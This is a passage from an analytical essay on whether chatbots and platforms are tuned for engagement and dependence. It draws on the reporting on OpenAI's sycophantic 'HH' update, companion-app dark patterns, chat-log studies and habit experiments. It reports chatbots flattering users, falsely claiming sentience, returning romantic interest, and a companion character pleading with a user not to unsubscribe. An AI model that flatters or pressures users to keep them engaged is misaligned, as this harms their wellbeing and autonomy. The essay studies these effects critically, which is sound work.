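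Later reporting makes that less certain. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

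So the flattering version did better on a measure with a one-day horizon, as it had on the immediate ratings. A much longer test might have come out differently, but nobody ran one. The reporting also doesn't establish how much the return rate counted in the decision, compared with users' stated preferences, or whether flattery brought people back. HH differed from the earlier version in several ways, and people may have returned for its better answers.

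The aftermath gives the patience view some support, since vocal users complained and the company acted within days. However, the version it restored, from late March, also had the problem. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the restored one. OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competitive pressure had never been greater. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. A firm whose value depends on profits many years away can thus still give its staff targets due within months.

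### What OpenAI says it measures

Between those two events, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which says the company measures success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to something useful.

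These return measures reach up to a month ahead. In the opening table, a month is long enough to make both the homework lesson and slow cultivation worthwhile, so a monthly measure could reward either. The comparison with the table is rough, because a return rate counts visits on certain dates rather than adding up ratings over time.

A published goal also doesn't show what a company does when its measures conflict. A company can easily record whether someone returned, but to find out whether they achieved what they came for, it usually has to ask them or guess from the conversation. In the one release decision that the *New York Times* reconstructed, the company gave favourable numbers more weight than the judgement of staff who had looked closely at the replies.

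### Whole conversations and memory

Training can extend beyond a single response, for example by simulating the rest of the conversation to score a reply, as Wu and colleagues do. OpenAI has lengthened some of its evaluations. In August 2025, it reported working with more than 90 physicians on scoring guides for complex, multi-turn conversations. It presented these guides as evaluation tools, not as a training reward.

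Longer evaluations address a known weakness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI acknowledged that year that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. One would expect training on single responses to lead to problems that appear only after many exchanges, though the company did not give that as the cause.

Persistent memory, which carries details about a user from one conversation to the next, doesn't by itself make a model plan further ahead. A model with a horizon of one reply can still use a stored note that a student dislikes criticism, and please that student more each week. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

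### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that within 200 days the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to pay for the free version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad system, it was available in 89 countries, and ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users.

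Advertising can make an additional visit profitable, which gives a platform a reason to be addictive in Ichihashi and Kim's model. ChatGPT's advertising revenue of $1 billion a year was still small per person, at less than a dollar for each of the more than 1 billion people using it each week at the time. The average was higher for people who saw advertisements, since some users saw none.

The system that picks ChatGPT's advertisements runs separately from the one that writes replies, so that a fault in one doesn't delay the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation. Using past turns this way doesn't mean the model plans ahead, and neither description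 implies that the reply-writing model receives any reward from advertising.

Despite the separation, advertising could still affect replies indirectly, through the choice of which model to release. If a company releases the reply model that brings people back most often, earning advertising revenue from each visit gives it more reason to choose that model. This is an inference from the incentives, and the published descriptions of the advertising system don't show that OpenAI makes release decisions this way.

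In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a newer format, "Sponsored Agents", which are business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. The sponsor is a third party with its own horizon. A business that expects to sell someone a sofa once has few later sales to lose by overselling it. OpenAI expects that person to return, so it has more reason to limit what the sponsor's chatbot may do.

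### Which messages come before long conversations

Researchers can also look for engagement-seeking behaviour in records of conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many of these people belonged to a support group, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as flattery or a claim to be sentient, and its labels matched the majority human rating on about 78 per cent of a checked sample.

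The researchers then estimated how many more messages followed each kind of message, controlling for its position in the conversation. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50 per cent longer. The two sides also echoed each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within the next three messages.

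These are correlations, and Moore and colleagues say that such topics might either promote heavy use or result from it. Someone who is lonely and has the whole night free may also be more likely both to declare love to a chatbot and to keep writing. The 19 people are far from typical users, and the length of a conversation doesn't measure whether they came back the next day.

Even if the messages did prolong conversations, that would not show that the chatbot was planning to prolong them. Returning a user's affection may please the user immediately, so training on single replies could produce this behaviour. A company that then chose between versions by conversation length would favour the more affectionate one. OpenAI says it does not judge success by time spent.

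### Features that bring people back tomorrow

The clearest evidence that systems are designed for repeat use comes from companion apps, which offer simulated friends and partners. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five of the most widely used (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) as they were in November 2025. A researcher followed a script through each app, before and after paying, and others annotated the recordings. The study counted 276 "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. 89 of these were in an open category, on which the annotators disagreed more often.

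Several features reward use over days or weeks. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day, and Linky shows this reward on the page that sells subscriptions. All three apps also have levels that track the user's "relationship" with a character, and reaching a new level can unlock more intimacy. Paradot told the user that it was creating memories, then asked for an upgrade before showing them. Users who quit lose their unspent currency and the levels they have earned, a loss much like the switching costs in Klemperer's markets.

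A daily reward gives a product a horizon of at least a day, even if the language model that writes its messages has a horizon of one reply. Such features show what designers chose to build, but not how the companies trained their models.

The researchers also tested how the characters replied to a message saying that the user was going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character asked the user not to go and said it would miss them "deeply", while those in Linky and Replika asked for a reason. If such replies persuade users to stay, they lower p in the exit threshold, as dependence does. But Rauh and colleagues recorded only single replies and didn't test whether real users changed their minds.

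## Whether keeping users means serving them

A daily bonus and a better recommendation can both bring someone back tomorrow, and a retention figure doesn't distinguish between the two visits. This is awkward for the patience view, because a company that wants to look further ahead usually starts by tracking who comes back. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) explicitly assumed that satisfied people use a system more often. Their reward for a return visit was a constant divided by the time since the previous visit, so the reward was 24 times as large when a shopper came back after an hour as after a day, whether the shopper was delighted or checking compulsively.

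### Two reasons to return

Suppose that a user's chance of coming back each day depends on b, the net benefit of using the service, and k, the cost of staying away. That cost might be a broken streak, the loss of saved conversations, or the discomfort of resisting a habit. Let the chance be

1/(1 + e^(−(b+k))),

an S-shaped curve on which only the sum of b and k matters. The table uses invented values.

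| Service | Net benefit (b) | Cost of staying away (k) | Daily return rate | Return rate if b or k rises by 0.5 | Return rate if k falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 2 | 0 | 88% | 92% | 88% |
| Sticky | −1 | 3 | 88% | 92% | 27% |

The sticky service makes its users worse off, yet they return just as often. In an A/B test, a feature that adds 0.5 to b would raise the return rate by as much as a streak that adds 0.5 to k. Retention alone can't show whether people stay because the service is good or because leaving is hard.

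If a change doesn't affect k, the difficulty of leaving, a higher return rate does mean a higher net benefit, at least as users judge it. How much we can learn about welfare from a field experiment on retention therefore depends on whether the change also made leaving harder.

### Advertising on Google and Facebook

Extra advertisements probably don't make a service harder to leave, so they are a fairly clean case for studying whether keeping users means serving them. The best-known study, now more than ten years old, is *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). It describes how Google measured "ads blindness", users' learned tendency to ignore search advertisements, and its opposite, "sightedness".

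An ordinary A/B test immediately shows how much extra advertisements earn. The advertisements users see also change how often they click later, but this effect is slower and much smaller, so seasonal swings in the immediate effect can hide it. To isolate it, Google showed two fixed groups of users different advertisements, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before.

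With a second design, Google measured users' learning as it happened. Each day, it gave the new treatment to a fresh random group that had otherwise seen the normal advertisements, and compared that group with one that had received the treatment from the start. Both groups saw the same thing that day, so they differed only in what they had seen before. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially.

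A curve of that shape gives a patience threshold. Suppose that extra advertisements raise daily revenue by g = 10 per cent immediately, but that users' learning eventually lowers it by ℓ = 15 per cent. If each day closes a share a = 0.05 of the remaining gap, the loss on day t is 15(1 − 0.95ᵗ) per cent. Setting the discounted gains equal to the discounted losses gives

γ* = g/(g + a(ℓ−g)) = 10/10.25 = 0.976,

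which is a horizon of 41 days. After two weeks the extra advertisements would still be bringing in about 2 per cent more per day than the company had earned without them. The daily balance turns negative on day 22, and the running total only after 57 days. (If ℓ were smaller than g, showing fewer advertisements would never pay, however patient the company.)

Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both the business and users. In 2011, it had also changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. This is good evidence for the patience view, since Google treated users better by measuring effects over months than it would have by measuring them over days.

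But the study's main outcome was clicks on advertisements, not retention or welfare. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper these results come from, uses "user satisfaction" to mean the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to.

Later work on Facebook did measure welfare. For years, Facebook kept advertisements out of the feeds of a random subset of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much Facebook was worth to 53,083 users, some with advertisements and some without, using choices with real stakes about giving it up. It found no significant difference between the two groups. The price someone demands for giving up a service includes k as well as b, so it is a doubtful measure of how much good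 Facebook does. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, because advertisements are unlikely to have changed k much.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that hid advertisements or replaced targeted ones with untargeted ones. Hiding 82 per cent of advertisements raised time on the platform by only 6 per cent. Advertisements push few people to the exit threshold, so patience gives Facebook little reason to show fewer. The other study suggests that users lose little as a result.

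### When the first month misleads

Two other experiments changed the quality of what people saw, and in both the early result was misleading. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports both experiments. The paper followed a workshop where 18 people from industry and academia, including staff of seven large platforms, compared what they knew.

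| Change | Early effect on use | Later effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped applying some quality scores, mainly ones that demote clickbait and pages full of advertisements | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |

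According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically decide whether to launch a change based on experiments lasting one to two weeks. Experiments that short would have led Facebook to drop the quality scores and YouTube to keep the trashy videos, and both would have ended up with less use. Team goals often cover 6 to 12 months, which would have been long enough to see this effect at YouTube but perhaps not at Facebook.

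Clickbait doesn't obviously make a service harder to leave, so the later rise in use probably reflects a better service. This is an inference, because the reported outcomes were all measures of use.

Notifications are a harder case because they can tell someone about a friend's message or keep a checking habit going, which raises k. On Instagram, Meta (2022) replaced a system that chose notifications by their predicted click rate with one that estimated how much each notification would change what the person did. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement didn't decline. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) describes a later system that penalizes repetitive notifications. This system reduced the daily number again and raised the share that people clicked.

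Most people would welcome fewer interruptions, and the results show that a company can provide this without losing use. But the 2022 system kept notifications for the people whose behaviour they changed most. Some of those people may have been glad of the reminder, while others may have been trying to use Instagram less. An older survey gives some reason to worry about the second group. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), people who reported problematic use received 27.4 per cent more notifications than others and responded to a larger share of them. (Heavy users naturally receive more, so the notifications may not have caused the problem.)

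### What Twitter's users said they wanted

If returning to a feed showed that people liked it, they should clearly prefer a feed that greatly increases their use. Twitter's ranked feed did increase use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running experiment in which users with a chronological feed viewed about 38 per cent fewer tweets per day than users with the ranked feed.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people preferred Twitter's ranked feed. They recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

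Users rated the tweets chosen by the ranking algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher, but rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets also made users angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations), though slightly happier (by 0.12).

A small preference per tweet could add up to a noticeably better half hour, so the overall result doesn't show that the extra use was unwanted. The political result is harder to explain that way. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also asked about only one moment and didn't measure how anyone fared later.

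Ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built on stated wishes might therefore please people more while making them more one-sided, and whether that serves them depends on what counts as welfare.

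A newer study suggests that the gap persisted after Twitter became X later in 2023. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their own values moderately well (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' own values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

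Epstein and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested causally, that replies are part of the cause. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values but also replied to posts they disagreed with, and X's ranking may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If this explanation is right, a user who keeps coming back to argue counts as a success by any measure of use.

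### Asking users instead

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys to ask users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Since few people answer, the platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the variation.

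Several platforms said that at least one such model correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. The researchers also report that platforms test different wordings to find questions whose answers agree with their existing quality measures, which makes the surveys less independent of those measures than they appear.

Choosing a survey question by how well it predicts retention can favor one about returning over one about whether the time was well spent, as a recent study from Meta shows. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions about recommended videos. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" predicted next-day return less well than answers to a question about how likely the person was to come back for more posts like it. Ranking partly by predicted answers to the question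 about returning improved retention, engagement and measures of content quality in a 14-day test.

Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, so they overlap only partly. In the earlier example, a user of the sticky service could truthfully answer "very likely" to the question about returning and "not at all" to the one about time. A company that picks the question that best predicts return will pick the one about returning, and won't learn how this user would have answered the other.

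Surveys of overall well-being come closer to measuring welfare, but they rarely detect any effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move well-being scores by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a large change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but had no effect on well-being.

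An average can also hide harm to a few people. If a change lowered well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for the most dependent 5 per cent of users and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.015 standard deviations. An experiment with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level would need about 70,000 people in each group to detect an average effect of that size. If the company knew who the dependent users were, it could detect the effect among them with about 175 in each group.

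User settings could in principle show what people want without a survey, but on most platforms no more than a few per cent of people use any controls beyond following accounts. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72 per cent did so, whereas 35 per cent left the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default. This suggests that users can't be relied on to adjust a service to suit themselves, and it also means that an unchanged setting is poor evidence of a preference.

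### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Retention is also hard to train on directly, because a return visit comes late and any of hundreds of recommendations could have caused it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, looked for earlier signs that someone would return.

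The researchers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict who these people would be from a single day's behaviour. Given one person who reached that level of activity and one who didn't, the model correctly identified which was which 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

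Saving images and following chains of related ones were good signs. Clicking a lot was a bad sign once the researchers adjusted for how many images each person had seen, though it had looked like a good one before the adjustment. They turned these findings into two rewards and a penalty. One reward was for saves and similar actions later in the session, discounted by how many steps later they came. The other was for interest in a new kind of content. The penalty was for images that people opened and quickly abandoned.

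In tests lasting three to four weeks, a reward for later downloads and screenshots raised the number of "successful" sessions by 0.36 per cent, and the number of weekly users rose by about 0.1 per cent. Opening one image is enough for a session to count as successful.

Pinterest first applied the penalty to any image that people closed within a second, and total figures for its home feed improved. Over a longer measurement period, however, less frequent users became less active. When these users looked at an image for only half a second, they often went on to save or click it, so the penalty was demoting images they wanted. After Pinterest lowered the limit to half a second for them, activity rose among both frequent and less frequent users, and people hid or reported fewer images.

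The main outcomes in Pinterest's tests were all sessions, time and active users. The fall in hidden and reported images is the closest the tests come to measuring users' own judgment. The argument for the rewards is that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to quicker returns. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is observational. The same sequence would also appear in someone who uses the app compulsively.

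### An experiment that could tell the difference

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that platforms exempt some users from design changes for 12 months or more, publish the combined results and submit them to independent audit. That would catch mistakes that a two-week test misses. But if the published results covered only how much people use the platform, a year of data would still reveal only the sum of b and k.

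Separating them requires changing k deliberately. The homework company could randomly assign students to an assistant that teaches or one that gives answers, then make leaving easier for half of each group by removing streaks and reminders and letting them take their notes and past conversations to a rival. If the students who could leave more easily returned about as often as the others, the obstacles had not been keeping them. If many more of them left, the obstacles had accounted for part of the company's retention.

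The company would also need a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on use, such as an unaided test at the end of the year. Removing streaks might harm students if the streaks had been getting them to practise, and return visits wouldn't show that harm. Removing streaks and reminders also wouldn't undo a habit that had already formed, which is one reason researchers also run experiments in which people stop using a service altogether.

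Everyone assigned at the start would have to sit the test, including students who had left. Suppose 75 students would score 7 out of 10 and 25 would score 3, for an average of 6. If the 25 weaker students quit and the company tested only those who remained, the average would rise to 7 even though nobody had learned more.

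## Whether use builds dependence that users do not foresee

Oberman's argument assumes that a system can increase its users' reliance on it, and the argument is strongest if users don't foresee this. To test either assumption, researchers have to change how much people use something, end the intervention, and record what happens next.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied whether use builds dependence that users do not foresee, with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Everyone installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps, counting only phone use.

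### Separating habit from lack of self-control

A randomly chosen quarter of participants received a bonus of $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, or $2.50 per hour given up. They learned of the bonus three weeks in advance. If people kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, their earlier use must have been increasing their later use, which economists call a habit.

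Separately, a random 60 per cent of participants could set daily time limits for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, so the resulting fall in use indicates how far people's behaviour departs from what they wanted beforehand.

| Three-week period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before payments began | −5 minutes |
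| While the bonus applied | −56 minutes |
| First period after it ended | −19 minutes |
| Second period after it ended | −12 minutes |

The time limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. At the end, 78 per cent of the people who could set limits still had ones strict enough to matter. On average they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. (About half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone.)

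The bonus results also show how fast the habit fades. As in Becker and Murphy's theory, past use builds a stock. Let a share 1−δ of it survive each three-week period, and let each unit of stock add z minutes of daily use. The 56 minutes that people gave up then lower use by 19 minutes in the next period, and both reductions carry over into the one after:

z(1−δ) × 56 = 19

z(1−δ) × 19 + z(1−δ)² × 56 = 12.

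Dividing the second equation by the first gives 19/56 + (1−δ) = 12/19, so 1−δ is about 0.29. With unrounded data, Allcott and colleagues get 0.30, which means about 70 per cent of the stock fades in three weeks, and z comes to 1.15.

The paper uses these numbers to calculate its best-known estimate, that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks, and Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed the self-control problem and had no other effect. Lower use then shrinks the stock, which lowers use again. A lasting cut of one minute reduces the stock by 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 units, which reduces use by a further 0.49 minutes. That further cut has the same effect in turn, so the total is 1/(1−0.49), or about 2 minutes. The 24-minute cut therefore grows to 48 minutes, which is 31 per cent of the 153 minutes of daily use.

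The experiment did not confirm the predicted doubling. The effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as the habit weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have waned. The share they observed directly is nearer 16 per cent, although most of the other assumptions they tried gave figures above 31 per cent. Participants also vary widely around the average. In the model, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 26 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

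The harm to the average person looks small. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from unwanted use at about 22 cents a day, close to what people would pay for the limits. The bonus raised a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

### Knowing about a habit without acting on it

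Participants predicted their own habits well. They expected the bonus to cut their use by 52 minutes a day, and the actual reduction was 56 minutes. They also correctly expected to keep using the apps less after the bonus ended.

They hardly acted on this knowledge, however. Someone who planned ahead would have started cutting back as soon as the bonus was announced, because a weaker habit makes it easier to earn the money later. With full foresight of the kind that rational addiction assumes, the estimates imply a cut of 16 minutes a day during the wait. In the second half of the wait, when planners would have had most reason to cut back, the actual figure was about 2 minutes. (Most of the 5-minute fall in the table came in the first half.)

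People also underestimated how much they would use the apps, but only by 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. They did so in every survey, even though each one had just shown them their recent average. In the model, this means they underestimated the pull of the apps by about a quarter.

So these users mostly foresaw the habit but behaved as if it didn't exist. Telling them that social media is habit-forming would therefore probably achieve little. The result also weakens the protection in Cabral's pricing model, which requires buyers to act on their foresight.

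### Liking an assistant and wanting it

A conversational assistant might create a different kind of habit. Psychologists distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually occur together, but people with addictions can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for such a split in two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In one, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

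The researchers made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activations at different strengths. The warm versions' replies included jokes, simulated emotion, personal confidences and claims of having had experiences, while the cold versions' replies were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. The table compares warm versions with cold ones in the four-week trial.

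| Outcome | Effect of a warm version |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

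The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank partly because people tired of them and partly because people grew to like the cold ones. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about 2 points a week in every group and somewhat faster with the warm versions. People's sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

That looks like wanting without liking, but the timing makes this interpretation uncertain. Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the coming goodbye more than a month of growing attachment. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. They were twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it once, but people were not randomly assigned to the two trials. The share who said goodbye did not differ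 significantly between the warm and cold versions.

Kirk and colleagues also classified people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, which they describe as a signal of dependency. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since a quarter of people would fall into this group if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern.

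A month of the warm versions had no discernible effect on people's health, and the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-conversation trial, again without random assignment, suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the personal ones had no effect.

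### Training on first impressions

Developers usually collect the preferences they train on from single interactions, when warmth appeals most. Suppose that making a model warmer lowers another quality, such as accuracy, by 6 points, and that the developer values that quality as much as engagingness. The warmer model wins by 5 points overall if it is judged on first conversations. Its lead in engagingness averages 7.4 points over the month, so it still wins by 1.4 on that measure, but it loses by 2 if it is judged on the twentieth conversation.

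Longer tests would therefore correct some of the error, but the warm versions were still ahead on ratings after 20 conversations. A company that replaced ratings with return visits might make matters worse. Return visits probably track wanting more closely than liking, and on the measures of wanting the warm versions did not lose ground. (Participants had agreed to talk every weekday, so the trial can't show who would have come back unprompted.)

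The first-day lead also matters for Oberman's threshold. If warmth builds reliance, as these trials suggest, its initial cost (c) is negative, so even a myopic assistant would cultivate. But the warmest versions put people off. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is the unaltered model and 1 the warmest version, appeal and attachment peaked at about 0.5. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28.

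### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Most people use assistants for practical tasks, not company, and may become dependent in other ways. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Of the participants, 84 per cent used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

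Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they asked relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT for. Two weeks after the blocking ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state, broader psychological well-being and working hours did not change significantly, although the researchers did not measure how much work people got done.

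The evidence of habit is weaker. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the others. But 326 participants shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. In the smartphone experiment, by contrast, the phones recorded the lasting fall in use. Either the ChatGPT users overestimated how much they had changed, or too few of them shared their records for a modest change to show.

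The trial provides limited evidence about dependence. People could join only if they would accept $40 a week to stop using AI, which probably excluded those who would have found it hardest to stop. In the two-week group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent in the one-day group, although adjusting for the dropouts gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in when they rated their loneliness.

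The fall in loneliness was larger among people who had held an account longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. But long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways, and daily minutes spent with AI made no difference.

### Heavy users and their well-being

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the result does not show how using it compares with not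 using it.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever condition they were in. This is a correlation, and lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more often. Still, it is the trial's finding most likely to be summarized as an effect of heavy use.

Any serious dependence may also be too rare to noticeably affect an average. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions, run alongside the trial. The analysis found no signs of emotional engagement in the vast majority of conversations. Even among the heaviest users of the voice mode, emotional exchanges made up a large share of use for only a small group, who were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

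Companion apps attract more such users. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at first tended to remain intensive users, and they also used chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Of the 439, 108 had quit. Intensive users were less likely to quit, which fits the idea that dependence makes people less likely to leave but could equally mean that people stay with a service they enjoy.

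Intensive use at the start was not directly linked to lower well-being a year later. The researchers found a small indirect link, of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier use. People who used the service more at the start also used it more a year later, and heavier current use was associated with less time with other people and lower well-being. But the second survey measured current use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so someone who became isolated that year for other reasons could show the same pattern. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take part in the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

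### Whether it amounts to attachment or addiction

Some researchers think that words like "addiction" are too strong. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a critical review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, had already questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

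According to *Human-AI attachment*, a review of the field, attachment in the strict sense requires that people seek the AI out when upset, consistently draw safety or comfort from it, and show significant distress when separated from it. By this standard, being a few points sadder at the end of a conversation is at most one part of attachment. Stronger reactions occur outside trials. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports research in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality.

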